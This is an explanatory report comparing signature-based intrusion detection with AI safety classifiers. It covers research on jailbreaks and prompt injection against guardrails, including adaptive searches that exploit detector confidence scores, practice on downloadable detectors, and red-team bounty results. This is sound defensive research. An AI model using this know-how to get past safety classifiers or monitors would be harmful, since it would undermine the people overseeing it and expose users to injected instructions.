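A rule that arrives late can still be useful if most of the attacks come after it. Gascon, Orfila and Blasco (2011), in *Analysis of update delays in Signature-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*, studied new Snort rules released from November 2007 to August 2010. They compared the rules' release dates with the dates when somebody disclosed the flaw, when the software's vendor released a patch to correct it, and when somebody published an exploit (working code that takes advantage of the flaw).

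| Event | Rules released after it | Median delay | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of the flaw | 87% | 27 days | 237 days |
| Release of a patch | 93% | 160 days | 138 days |
| Publication of an exploit | 96% | 145.5 days | 403 days |

The rows describe different sets of flaws because the databases did not give every date for every flaw, so subtracting one delay from another does not show, for example, that patches came out four months before disclosure. The averages are also sensitive to a few extreme cases. One flaw was disclosed in 1999, and a rule followed soon afterwards. It later emerged that attackers could also reach the flaw through another network protocol, which the rule did not cover. The second rule came out 3,401 days after the disclosure.

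Half of the rules came out more than 145 days after the exploit. Gascon and colleagues nevertheless concluded that rules and exploits usually appear at almost the same time, because the most common delay was close to zero. The measured delays may overstate the problem, since the study counted only new rules and could have missed flaws that an older rule already covered. But they understate the delay for many users, because only paying subscribers received new rules at once. Others had to wait another 30 days to get them free.

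A rule that comes out after a patch is useful mainly because it can protect computers that haven't been patched. Many administrators don't install patches immediately, because a patch may require a restart or break something else. Microsoft had to revise eight of the patches for its 49 bulletins from 2003 because of side effects. Wang, Guo and colleagues cited an earlier estimate that more than 90% of attacks exploited known flaws.

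A signature cannot protect anyone from a zero-day attack, which exploits a flaw before its public disclosure. Bilge and Dumitras (2013), in *Investigating Zero-Day Attacks*, measured how long such attacks lasted, using data that the antivirus company Symantec had collected from 11 million computers. They identified malicious files that exploited known flaws, then searched a history of downloads to see whether anyone had downloaded those files before the flaws became public. The history covered about 300 million files, including many that no antivirus product had recognised as malicious at the time.

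They found 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure, 11 of which nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks lasted 312 days on average before the flaw became public, ranging from 19 days to two and a half years. Some may have lasted longer, if they began before the download records did. The method could find only attacks for which Symantec had eventually written a signature. It missed about eight known zero-day flaws a year, including some that attackers had used against selected targets or with files that changed their form.

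Fifteen of the 18 flaws led to attacks on fewer than 1,000 of the 11 million computers, but the worm Conficker infected about 370,000 machines over more than two months without being detected. After disclosure, attacks became far more common, and the number of new malicious files exploiting these flaws rose by between 183 and 85,000 a day. Other criminals also followed disclosures closely. Within 30 days of disclosure, attackers were exploiting 42% of the flaws from 2008 to 2011 that Bilge and Dumitras tracked. Over roughly the same period, half of Snort's rules took more than 27 days to come out, so many must have arrived after the attacks had started.

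So signatures did little for the first victims but could protect many of those attacked later. That later protection matters little when the first victim is the main target, as with Stuxnet, a worm that used four zero-day flaws to attack industrial control systems.

### The best case for signatures

The most favourable evidence comes from Fox-IT, a security company that monitors other organisations' networks. In *Ruling the Rules*, Vermeer, Van Eeten and Gañán (2022) studied about 130,000 rules, some bought from vendors and some written by Fox-IT staff, that the company had used on hundreds of networks. The alerts and incidents date from mid-2009 to mid-2018, with gaps in the last year because the company was changing its logging system. Vermeer's summary on the website of NCC Group, another security company, gives the period as nine years in one place and 13 in another. The longer figure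 is the span of the rule histories, from 2008 to 2021.

Over those nine years, the rules raised about 62 million alerts. Analysts judged 1.2% worth investigating and grouped them into about 150,000 incidents. They classed 69,471 of these as true incidents and 13,589 as carrying some risk to the client. In 106 cases, an attacker broke in before the analysts could stop it.

Vermeer concludes that, of the true incidents the company detected, it caught 99.8% before they became successful attacks. That figure is inflated by the many incidents that analysts labelled "not interesting". Among the risky ones, the share is 99.2%, which is still impressive. But this success was not due to signatures alone. Analysts investigated the incidents and warned clients, and some of the attacks would presumably have failed anyway because the target did not have the flaw. Vermeer and colleagues also examined 50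 of the rules that raised the most alerts. About half concerned scanning or attempts to exploit known flaws, which attackers direct at the whole internet every day.

The larger problem is that the count omits attacks that no rule detected. Vermeer acknowledges this but is confident that they are too few to change the result much. In percentage terms that may be right. Suppose the company monitored 300 networks and each suffered two unnoticed break-ins over the nine years. The share of attacks stopped in time would fall only from 99.8% to 99.0%. But the number of successful attacks, which the clients would care about more, would rise from 106 to 706.

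The study also contains a reason to suspect that misses were common. It compared the company's own rules with those of two leading vendors and found almost no overlap, either in what the rules looked for or in the web addresses they listed. Vermeer and colleagues infer that each set covers a different and very limited part of the threats. If two large collections of attacks have almost nothing in common, there are probably many more attacks that appear in neither. (Two vendors may also write different rules for the same attack, in which case the real overlap is larger than it looks.)

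Rules led to the most incidents when they were new. The company's own rules led to an average of about four incidents each in their first week, and the rate fell sharply within several weeks. Attackers may have moved on to new methods, and clients may have fixed the flaws that the older rules covered. The protection therefore depended on a steady supply of new rules. The company's staff wrote rules for threats to its own clients that they felt the vendors had neglected. They wrote only about 2,000, compared with tens of thousands from vendors, but these rules played a part in 27% of the true incidents.

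At least 85% of the rules never raised an alert. A rule that never matches anything is little burden to keep, so the effort was not necessarily wasted. One developer the researchers interviewed said the staff kept old rules because nobody could be certain that attackers had stopped using the old version of a tool.

### What vendors added to signatures

By the time of these studies, commercial products no longer relied on signatures alone. The CloudAV system included two engines that ran a suspicious file in an isolated environment and recorded what it did to the computer and the network. According to Gascon and colleagues, commercial network monitors had also added behaviour analysis and the ability to block attacks instead of only reporting them.

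Symantec took another approach and gave each unfamiliar file a reputation score, based partly on how many computers had it. An attacker who changes a file for every victim avoids the signatures, but each copy is then extremely rare, which makes it suspicious. Bilge and Dumitras thought such scores could make zero-day attacks less effective, since most of them reached few computers. But many harmless files are rare too. Oberheide and colleagues ran their system in a university computer lab where students created new programs every time they compiled their coursework, and a score based only on rarity would have treated those programs much like new viruses.

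Customers were slow to use the newer methods. Gascon and colleagues cite a 2010 industry report which found that about 65% of new network monitoring systems ran only the signatures the vendor recommended. No more than a quarter blocked attacks automatically, and only about a tenth of companies made advanced use of their systems, such as writing their own signatures or looking for anomalies. The main obstacle was false alarms, which are a nuisance if the system only reports what it flags but can interrupt a business if the system blocks it.

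Signatures remain in use despite repeated predictions, some from around 2000, that they would die out. Teuwen and Zambon (2025) observe in *Ruling the Unruly* that many of the teams that monitor organisations' networks still rely heavily on them.

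## How well do AI validators catch attacks they were not built from?

Results vary widely across published tests of AI validators. In some tests, attackers succeed almost every time, while in others they succeed once or twice in thousands of hours of work. This is partly because some validators are better than others, and partly because testers disagree about what counts as a success.

### Familiar prompts and new ones

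Holm found that the network monitor Snort did much worse on attacks newer than its rules. Young (2025) made a similar comparison in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, testing ten publicly available classifiers built to recognise harmful requests by organisations including Meta, Google and Alibaba. The test used 1,300 prompts from public collections and 145 new ones. The classifier with the best overall score, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones.

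The new set contained 135 harmful prompts and 10 harmless ones. Young puts its margin of error at about 8 percentage points, much too small to explain a drop of 57 points. A bigger problem is that these figures measure accuracy, which combines the detection rate with the false alarm rate, and the public set contained 500 harmless conversations, which most of the classifiers easily got right. Meta's LlamaGuard-3-8B, for example, fell from 51.1% to 24.8%, but Young's separate figures for harmful and harmless prompts imply that it detected only about a fifth of the harmful prompts in either set. Its accuracy fell because the new set had so few harmless prompts for it to classify correctly. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard shows a real drop in detection, from about 90% of the harmful public prompts to about 30% of the new ones.

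Qwen3Guard's developers may have trained it on the public prompts or similar ones, which Young suspects but could not prove. The new prompts may also have been harder. Young wrote them in styles that seemed likely to succeed, and some of the published examples are questions an honest employee might ask. Passing such a question is not necessarily a mistake, because the harm depends on who is asking and why.

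Young tested prompts rather than outputs. Harm may be easier to recognise in outputs, since a vague question can draw a reply full of working instructions. If the model refuses to answer, there is nothing to block.

Two of the classifiers sometimes gave no verdict. NVIDIA's Nemotron-Safety-8B responded to 13.6% of the prompts as a chatbot would, and IBM's Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B did so for 11.1%. Some of these responses contained material the classifiers were supposed to block. Both are language models that their developers adapted for classification, and Young thinks they fell back on their original training. An application can limit the damage by never showing a classifier's response to users and by blocking any content that doesn't get a clear verdict.

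### Attackers who adapt

Young gave every classifier the same fixed list of prompts. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, instead adapted their attacks to each defence. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, they retested twelve published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported that attackers almost never succeeded, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve defences.

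Four of the defences were detectors, separate classifiers that look for attacks. Three are small language models that their developers trained on harmless text and known attacks, so they are close to inexact signatures. The fourth, Google's Model Armor, is proprietary. Nasr and colleagues used each detector to protect an agent running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks such as handling email and booking travel. They then ran an automated search for injections that would make the agent carry out an attacker's task.

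| Detector | Ordinary tasks completed | Success of a standard old attack | Success of adaptive attacks | Median tries before first success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 21 |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 30 |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 22 |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 46 |

PIGuard stopped the old attack every time, but the adaptive search got past it on 71% of the tasks. The agent also completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks with PIGuard in place, compared with 74% without it. PromptGuard barely interfered with ordinary tasks, but it stopped almost no attacks.

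How much a detector helps also depends on the model it protects. With OpenAI's GPT-5 Mini and no detector, the search succeeded on 75% of the tasks. PIGuard reduced this to 49% and Model Armor to 56%, while the other two detectors did not reduce it.

A check that needs no attack samples can fail in the same way. MELON, another of the twelve defences, runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a neutral one. If both runs make the same tool call, the call probably came from something the agent read rather than from the user, so MELON flags it. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MELON stopped the old attack every time, but the adaptive search succeeded on 89% of the tasks.

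### Did the attackers have too many advantages?

Real attackers may have less information and computing power. After every try, the search received each detector's confidence score, which a deployed service can withhold. Nasr and colleagues also assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not the resources needed to break it.

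The limit of 800 tries per task seems to have mattered little. With Gemini, the search's median success took between 21 and 46 tries, depending on which of the four detectors it faced. The search usually stopped making progress after 100 to 200 tries.

Withholding information from attackers helps more, though not enough. When the agent ran on Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, the automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how MELON worked, and 95% with full information. Nasr and colleagues also held a competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The contestants did not know that a defence might be in place and got their feedback from watching the agent. At least one contestant succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the search attempted. The search succeeded in 69% of them.

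However, most attempts in the competition failed. Against the Protect AI detector, between 0% and 32.5% of submissions worked, depending on the model behind the detector. On a live service, that many failures could alert the operators to an attacker.

The contestants could also see the agent's reasoning and actions, whereas someone who plants an instruction in a stranger's inbox may never find out what happened. This lack of feedback helps defenders, but attackers can reduce that advantage by practising on a private copy of the detector. PromptGuard, for example, is available to download.

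### From written rules to a classifier

The strongest evidence in favour of validators comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) built validators from a written list of rules, called a constitution, instead of a collection of attacks. The rules describe what the system should block and what it should allow. The version for chemical weapons, for example, forbids purifying restricted chemicals and permits explaining high-school chemistry.

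A language model that was not trained to refuse requests then writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. This produces labelled examples without anyone having to attack the system first.

The researchers then use software to vary the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them and rewriting them in the style of known jailbreaks. A model given descriptions of known jailbreak methods also writes new attacks. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text so that the classifiers learn not to block it, and train one classifier on prompts and another on outputs.

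After each token the main model writes, the output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the system stops the answer. Users therefore don't have to wait for a check on the whole text, though they may see the beginning of a harmful answer before the system stops it.

If Anthropic wants to cover another subject, it can change the rules and generate new examples. The first premise of the argument against signatures, that they require a sample of the attack, therefore does not apply to the harmful content. It still applies in part to how an attack is disguised, because the training data includes known styles of jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues found that adding more kinds of rewriting to that data generally improved the classifiers, which suggests that the classifiers learn something about the form of attacks.

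### The first generation under attack

Anthropic invited 405 people to red-team (attack to find weaknesses in) a prototype safeguard for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. About 183 people actively took part and spent an estimated 4,720 hours (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). They tried to get the model to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. To win the full prize, a participant had to get answers to all ten with a single method, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

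None of the 113 reports they submitted achieved this, although nine contained answers to more than six of the questions. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as an unprotected model would give, no report contained answers to more than five. But the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary Claude.ai traffic, so Anthropic could not have deployed it.

A revised version used smaller classifiers and a longer list of permitted topics. It raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model. The researchers tested it on 5,681 automatically generated jailbreak attempts that used methods they had left out when varying the training examples. The protected model refused over 95% of them, compared with 14% for Claude with only its own safety training. This is a far better result than Snort's on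 new attacks, but these attacks did not change when they failed.

On a sample of the red-teamers' prompts, 14% succeeded against a model with only its safety training. Adding the prompt classifier reduced this to 2%, and then adding the output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

In February 2025, Anthropic opened a protected version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's web page *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. Nobody got answers to all eight questions in the first five days. Four participants then did, one of them with a universal jailbreak. Another used a method that was borderline universal: it needed substantial changes for some questions and relied on parts of the answer to the last one.

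The challenge was easier than a real attack in one respect, because an automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough harmful detail, whereas a criminal would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although it could have updated them on a live service.

### Reading the question with the answer

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that further red-teaming of a first-generation system found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", meaning attacks that get answers to more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives. Four of the 13 attacks got answers to all eight questions, and these four took an average of 27 hours to find.

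One weakness was that the output classifier read each answer without the question. "Keep it at 80 degrees for two hours" could come from a recipe for beef or for a poison, and only the rest of the conversation shows which. Cunningham and colleagues therefore replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which reads the prompt first, then reads the answer alongside it as the model writes. Red-teamers found two high-risk vulnerabilities in this version, one of which took 100 hours to discover and drew answers to all eight questions. But the classifier cost about 50% more to run than the pair it replaced.

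To reduce computation, Cunningham and colleagues used a small check to decide which exchanges needed a larger one. In the final system, the small check is a probe on the main model's internal activations. They estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion.

Training the probe is awkward because each label applies to a whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Many harmful answers begin with harmless sentences, and an ordinary training method would teach the probe to give those high scores too. The researchers averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word would not cause an exchange to be flagged. They then gave the token at position t a weight proportional to exp(z_t), where z_t is the averaged score. Errors therefore count most where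 the averaged score most strongly indicates harm, and the probe can give a harmless opening a low score with almost no penalty.

When the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a larger classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's, and the system refuses if the final score is too high. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe sent about 5.5% of exchanges to the larger classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all exchanges. The probe's threshold can be low because a false alarm at this stage uses some computing time but does not annoy a user. But if the probe misses an attack, the larger classifier never checks it.

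| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-teaming queries | Ordinary traffic refused | Cost of the checks (first generation = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Probe, then larger classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

The first-generation system in this comparison is Cunningham and colleagues' own implementation, with its own threshold, which is probably why it refused so much less than the 2025 version. If its checks added about 24% to the compute needed to run the model, as the 2025 version's did, the final system's checks add less than 1%. The refusal figures include any justified refusals, so the false alarm rate may be lower.

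Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system. They found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours, and no method that got the system to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model. The reduction in compute is clear, but the evidence for better protection is weaker. At the first generation's rate, red-teamers would have found about four vulnerabilities on average in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none by luck.

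A bounty programme can also miss attacks that more determined attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak that got fully detailed answers from the version with two separate classifiers. Experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for that version, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools.

Even a successful jailbreak may be of limited use to an attacker, because it can make the model's answers worse. Cunningham and colleagues measured how two attacks, of the kinds that had worked against the first generation, affected Claude Opus 4's performance on difficult science questions. Its score fell from 74.2% to 49% under one attack and to 32.3% under the other. The large difference suggests that an attacker might find another method that lowers performance less.

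### Why did Anthropic's classifiers do better?

Some of the difference comes from how the studies defined failure. Nasr and colleagues counted an attacker as successful on a task if any of up to 800 tries worked. Anthropic's red-teamers needed one method that worked on every question. If Sharma and colleagues had counted each question separately, the prototype would have failed on all ten, since even the most resistant question was answered in four reports and the easiest in more than 30. The software developer Willison (2025) criticised the requirement to answer every question, arguing that a jailbreak that works on only some questions still reveals a worrying gap.

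Anthropic's definition makes sense for weapons, which take many steps to build. The most successful red-teamer got fully detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an attacker had an independent 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of 20 steps, the chance of getting all 20 would be about 1 in 27,000. The protection is probably weaker, because the steps are not independent and someone with some training could fill in the gaps. Sharma and colleagues offer a similar calculation only as an illustration. This reasoning does not apply to prompt injection, where a single success may be enough.

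But the definition cannot explain everything. Sharma and colleagues' test on 5,681 jailbreak attempts counted every attempt separately, as Young's test did, and the protected model still refused over 95%. (The two sets of attacks were different, so the gap between 95% and Qwen3Guard's 30% is only a rough guide.)

Recognising harm instead of attacks is not a full explanation, because the classifiers that Young tested were also supposed to recognise harmful requests, and several of them did badly. Anthropic's rules are more specific about what is harmful and what is not, and its output classifier can look for the harmful information itself.

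Another approach is to train a detector only on harmless prompts. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) did this in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics*, using how a prompt's internal representation changes as a model processes it. Their detector caught 95% of jailbreaks on Llama 2 at a false alarm rate of 5%. When attacks were adapted to the detector, it still caught 85% on Vicuna, another small model from 2023, while an older detector's rate fell almost to zero against similar attacks. This is encouraging, but Zhang and colleagues designed the adaptive attack themselves, and other researchers may find a stronger one.

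A narrow subject probably helps a validator a lot. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to purify a nerve agent, so a validator can be strict about it without troubling many users. Even so, Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms rose more noticeably on questions about chemistry. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about testing at the UK government's AI Security Institute, Davies (2025) reported that getting past safeguards took five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content.

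That comparison also reflects developers' greater effort to prevent biological misuse than most other harms. Davies attributed the improvement in safeguards to engineering investment and found that more capable models were barely more resistant to jailbreaks. In some cases, the time needed to jailbreak a model rose from ten minutes to seven hours between models released six months apart. Sharma and colleagues found that larger classifiers and more training data both improved detection. Making the prompt classifier larger also narrowed the gap in detection between familiar and unfamiliar attacks.

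In two of the families that Young tested, the smaller classifier was more accurate than the larger one, so size alone does not guarantee accuracy. Anthropic's results are most likely due to both a precisely defined subject and a great deal of work on it. A company that wants to protect a general-purpose agent with a small downloaded detector has neither, and should expect results closer to those of Nasr and colleagues.

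### Safeguards on 2026 models

Developers have since extended these methods to cyberattacks, where honest and harmful requests are harder to tell apart. A security consultant testing a client's network may ask the same question as a criminal. SecurityBrief UK reports that Anthropic divides cyber activity into four groups for Claude Fable 5, a model it released in June 2026. The safeguards block clearly prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and "high-risk dual use", which includes penetration testing (breaking into a system with its owner's permission). Blocking both means the classifiers don't have to separate honest users from criminals, but many security professionals lose access to help with legitimate work.

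When Fable 5's classifiers detect such a request, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, handles it instead. Anthropic reports in its system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks, that Fable 5 therefore performs about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests. So the classifiers must catch most of the requests in those tests. This is useful evidence about ordinary requests for help with hacking. But the tests measure ability, and disguised requests are harder to catch than open ones.

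The evidence on disguised requests is mixed. According to DEV Community, a website for programmers, Anthropic said that more than 1,000 hours of outside testing had produced no universal jailbreak of Fable 5. Within days of the launch, a researcher claimed to have broken the model's safety controls. Anthropic replied that the demonstration did not bypass the classifiers, according to Daily Security Review's *Anthropic Disputes Jailbreak Claim Against Claude Fable 5* (2026). Both sides could be right, because a model can write something objectionable that its classifiers were never meant to block. Anthropic later published a list of the harms the classifiers do and do not cover, and a draft scale for jailbreak severity, which should make such claims easier to judge.

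OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in the company's own cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The company attributes this improvement to new ways of training the model itself, which it uses alongside separate classifiers, so the figure is not a validator's detection rate. OpenAI also checks that Astra resists jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which is a sensible way to keep old weaknesses from returning but provides little evidence about new attacks.

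Government testers have continued to bypass AI safeguards. Digital Today reports that in a 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute took about six hours of red-teaming to find a bypass that worked on every malicious prompt the testers had prepared. In February 2026, the institute also announced an automated method that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

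## Can fast updates close the gap?

A developer who cannot stop a new attack the first time can still try to stop it soon afterwards. Whether that is enough depends on how often attackers find working attacks and how long each one stays effective.

### A race between two rates

If new working attacks appear at an average rate r, and each keeps working for an average time T before a fix blocks it, then an average of rT attacks are unblocked at any moment. If attacks appear at random and independently, the chance that none is unblocked at a given moment is e^(−rT).

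As an illustration, suppose two new attacks appear each month and each works for 15 days. Then rT = 2 × 0.5 = 1, so on average one attack works at any given time, and 37% of the time none does. If the developer fixes each attack within a day, rT falls to about 0.07, and no attack works about 94% of the time. Attackers would still have a working attack for roughly 24 days a year in total.

The survival time includes the days before anyone notices the attack. If the operator takes 14 days to notice an attack and one day to fix it, cutting the fix to an hour only raises the chance that no attack is active from 37% to 39%. Most of the gain has to come from noticing attacks sooner.

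The model's biggest omission is attacks that nobody notices. Suppose the developer fixes nine attacks in ten within a day but never learns of the tenth. Unnoticed attacks then accumulate at 0.2 a month, so about 2.4 still work after a year, and the chance that no attack works falls from 94% to about 9%. In practice, some would stop working when the developer replaced the AI model or changed the validator for other reasons. But others could plausibly last a long time, since the zero-day attacks that Bilge and Dumitras found had lasted 312 days on average before anyone disclosed the flaw.

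The model also gives an attack that one person uses once the same weight as one that thousands of people copy from a website. It assumes that every fix is complete and that attacks arrive independently, although attackers will probably try to alter an attack that stops working. However, a broad fix can also block attacks that nobody has tried yet, which lowers r as well as T.

### From one example to a fix

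To update a validator, somebody has to notice that an attack has succeeded, collect a copy of it, generate variants, retrain the validator or write a rule, test the result for false alarms, and deploy it. Antivirus companies have worked in much this way for decades, often slowly. McAfee's signatures took 48 days on average to catch up with the programs in Oberheide and colleagues' collection.

For language models, the idea goes back to *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024), which proposed that developers watch for new jailbreaks and block each whole class after seeing a handful of examples, rather than look for a defence that resists every jailbreak. The experiment covered generating variants and retraining, using six jailbreak strategies against GPT-4o and two smaller open models, each behind a classifier that checked prompts.

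The defender saw one successful example of each strategy. Another language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations of each example, each with a different harmful request. The researchers retrained the classifier on these imitations and on ordinary conversations, and set its threshold so that it would refuse about as often as before. Attacks that used the same strategies then succeeded 99.6% less often, and attacks that used altered versions the defender had not seen succeeded 93.6% less often.

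Most of the benefit came from the imitations. Retrained on only the original examples, the classifier let through about 12% of attacks, counting the familiar and altered versions together. With 1,000 imitations per strategy, it let through about 1.3%.

Peng and colleagues also tried a method much closer to a strict signature, using a language model to write regular expressions that matched the examples and their imitations. After one example of each strategy, these patterns cut the success of the same strategies more than fifteenfold. Automation made the signatures quick to write, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered versions than the retrained classifier did.

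The altered versions came from a fixed set of changes, so they do not show how the updated classifier would perform against an attacker who kept probing it. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that attackers who learn how the updates work may be able to exploit this. The false alarm results may also make the retrained classifier look slightly better than it is, because it had learned from the collection of conversations that supplied the harmless examples, while the original had probably never seen that collection.

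In their experiment, Peng and colleagues assumed that someone would notice the attacks, since a slower check, such as a human review, could recognise a harmful answer after the user had received it. They suggest two reasons why developers might often learn of a jailbreak in time. Many people who find jailbreaks mean no harm and may report them, particularly for a reward. Attackers may also try a method on something trivial, such as getting the model to swear, before they use it for anything dangerous.

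Peng and colleagues do not recommend relying on fast updates alone where one harmful output can cause great damage. Updates work better when an attacker needs a long series of answers, because the developer may close the gap before the attacker finishes.

### What a security company has to do

Swanda, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection*, describe the whole cycle as the technology company Cisco runs it for customers. Every night, a program collects the previous day's research papers, security blogs and reports of software flaws. Staff add attacks that they find themselves. A language model reads each item, and the system gives it a priority score:

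P = (A + 0.5M + S + 0.5E) / 3

A is the priority of the attack methods, M is the priority of the affected models, S is the credibility of the source, and E reflects how easy the attack is to carry out and whether staff could easily write a signature or generate training data for it. The score runs from 0 to 5. An important method (A = 5) that affects a fairly important model (M = 4), is easy to use (E = 4) and comes from an unreviewed paper (S = 2) would score about 3.7. Items above a threshold go to a human analyst, and the system archives the rest, so analysts may not see an attack that scores too low until it turns up somewhere else.

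Cisco's fastest response to an attack is a signature, a pattern that an analyst writes using a tool originally made for classifying malicious software. The system runs the pattern over a large store of past prompts to see what else it would block. If the results look right, the signature goes to a test environment and then gradually to customers. Swanda and colleagues regard signatures as a stopgap that protects customers while the company retrains its classifiers. The signature shortens T for the exact attack, and the retrained classifier may lower r by catching similar attacks.

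A program creates training examples for the classifier by applying the new attack method to a list of harmful requests. Cisco can do this as soon as it understands the method, without waiting to collect many real cases. Releasing the retrained classifier takes longer, from several days to weeks. The new version first runs in "shadow mode", where it classifies live traffic without blocking anything, so that staff can compare its results with the current version's. Customers then move to the new version gradually, and the old one stays available in case something goes wrong.

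This caution lets some attacks through, but skipping it could be worse. Retraining can make a classifier block harmless requests that it used to allow, and Swanda and colleagues point to security updates that broke customers' critical systems. The tests take time because false alarms are rare. If a validator wrongly flags one harmless request in 1,000, a tester needs about 10,000 harmless requests to see ten false alarms. A popular chatbot receives that many in moments, but a small company's assistant might take weeks.

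Swanda and colleagues say that customers' use has validated the system, but they give no detection rates or measured response times. Their account shows how a company can organise fast updates, but not whether the updates arrive fast enough. The nightly collection also depends mostly on published material, so an attack that a criminal keeps private may go unnoticed until it appears in the records that customers allow Cisco to inspect.

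### Letting the validator update itself

A system could notice more of these private attacks by learning from its own traffic. In *GuardrailAgent*, Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026) built one that does this without human involvement. It checks both prompts and answers by comparing them with known jailbreak prompts, summaries of published attack methods, and answers from jailbroken models, all of which it stores. It also searches for new datasets and papers at an interval the operator sets. When the prompt check misses an attack that the answer check catches, the system can store that prompt and recognise similar ones later.

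With its stores filled, GuardrailAgent detected 93.9% of jailbreaks aimed at ChatGLM3-6B, a small open model, while Meta's Llama Guard 4 detected 72.0%. However, GuardrailAgent also flagged 1.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 0.1% for Llama Guard 4, so some of its lead may come from a stricter threshold. On a service with a million harmless prompts a day, the difference would mean about 15,000 extra false alarms daily.

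To see how much the system could learn from traffic alone, Chang and colleagues emptied its stores and turned off the outside searches. The prompt check detected 3.3% of attacks at first and 80.0%, averaged over three runs, after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. Several attacks that reuse a template became almost completely detectable after a few examples, because their copies look much alike. The system learned far less about two attacks that a language model rewrites for each request. Even with full stores, it detected only 70% to 91% of those, depending on the attack and the target model.

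Another test shows why detecting missed attacks is the hard part. Chang and colleagues used only jailbreaks that had drawn harmful answers from an unprotected ChatGLM3-6B. The prompt check missed 13.7% of these, and the answer check caught 15.9% of those missed attacks. About five in six of the attacks that got past the prompt check would therefore have given the system nothing to learn from. An automatic update loop can be fast and still improve slowly if its output validator misses most failures.

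Chang and colleagues also reworded prompts repeatedly to make them look less like the stored examples. The prompt check as a whole still detected them well, apparently because the rewording did not hide the underlying method. But the researchers chose the rewordings themselves, and they picked three old target models for their weak built-in safeguards. The checks are also slow for a chatbot, taking 6.8 seconds for the prompt and 3.6 for the answer, and cost about $0.009 in total.

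### More attacks or more kinds of attack?

A developer who learns from attacks might want to collect as many as possible. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested this for prompt injection. Two automated tools, PISmith and RL-Hammer, attacked an agent running on the small open model Qwen3-4B in 560 practice tasks. PISmith hijacked the agent at least once in 68.75% of the tasks and produced 7,132 successful attacks. RL-Hammer did so in 33.39% of the tasks and produced 4,282.

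The researchers retrained one copy of the model on each collection, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without carrying out the attacker's. They then attacked both copies in 40 other tasks, using three methods that neither copy had been trained on. Under the method that worked best against each copy, the one trained on PISmith's larger collection carried out the attacker's task 47.5% of the time, compared with 27.5% for the one trained on RL-Hammer's collection.

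Those percentages represent 19 and 11 of 40 tasks, and the difference of eight could be partly luck. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, also points out that simple attacks had already beaten the unprotected model on all 40, so the rates describe known weak spots, not ordinary use. He and colleagues repeated the comparison with another model and retraining method. PISmith's collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four combinations, but outside the main result the gap never exceeded two tasks.

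| Model and retraining method | Trained on PISmith's attacks | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, rewards | 47.5% | 27.5% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-4B, imitation | 12.5% | 15.0% | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, rewards | 27.5% | 25.0% | 10.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, imitation | 20.0% | 15.0% | 5.0% |

(The figures are the highest hijack rates under the three attack methods. In retraining by imitation, the model learns to copy what it did when there was no attack.)

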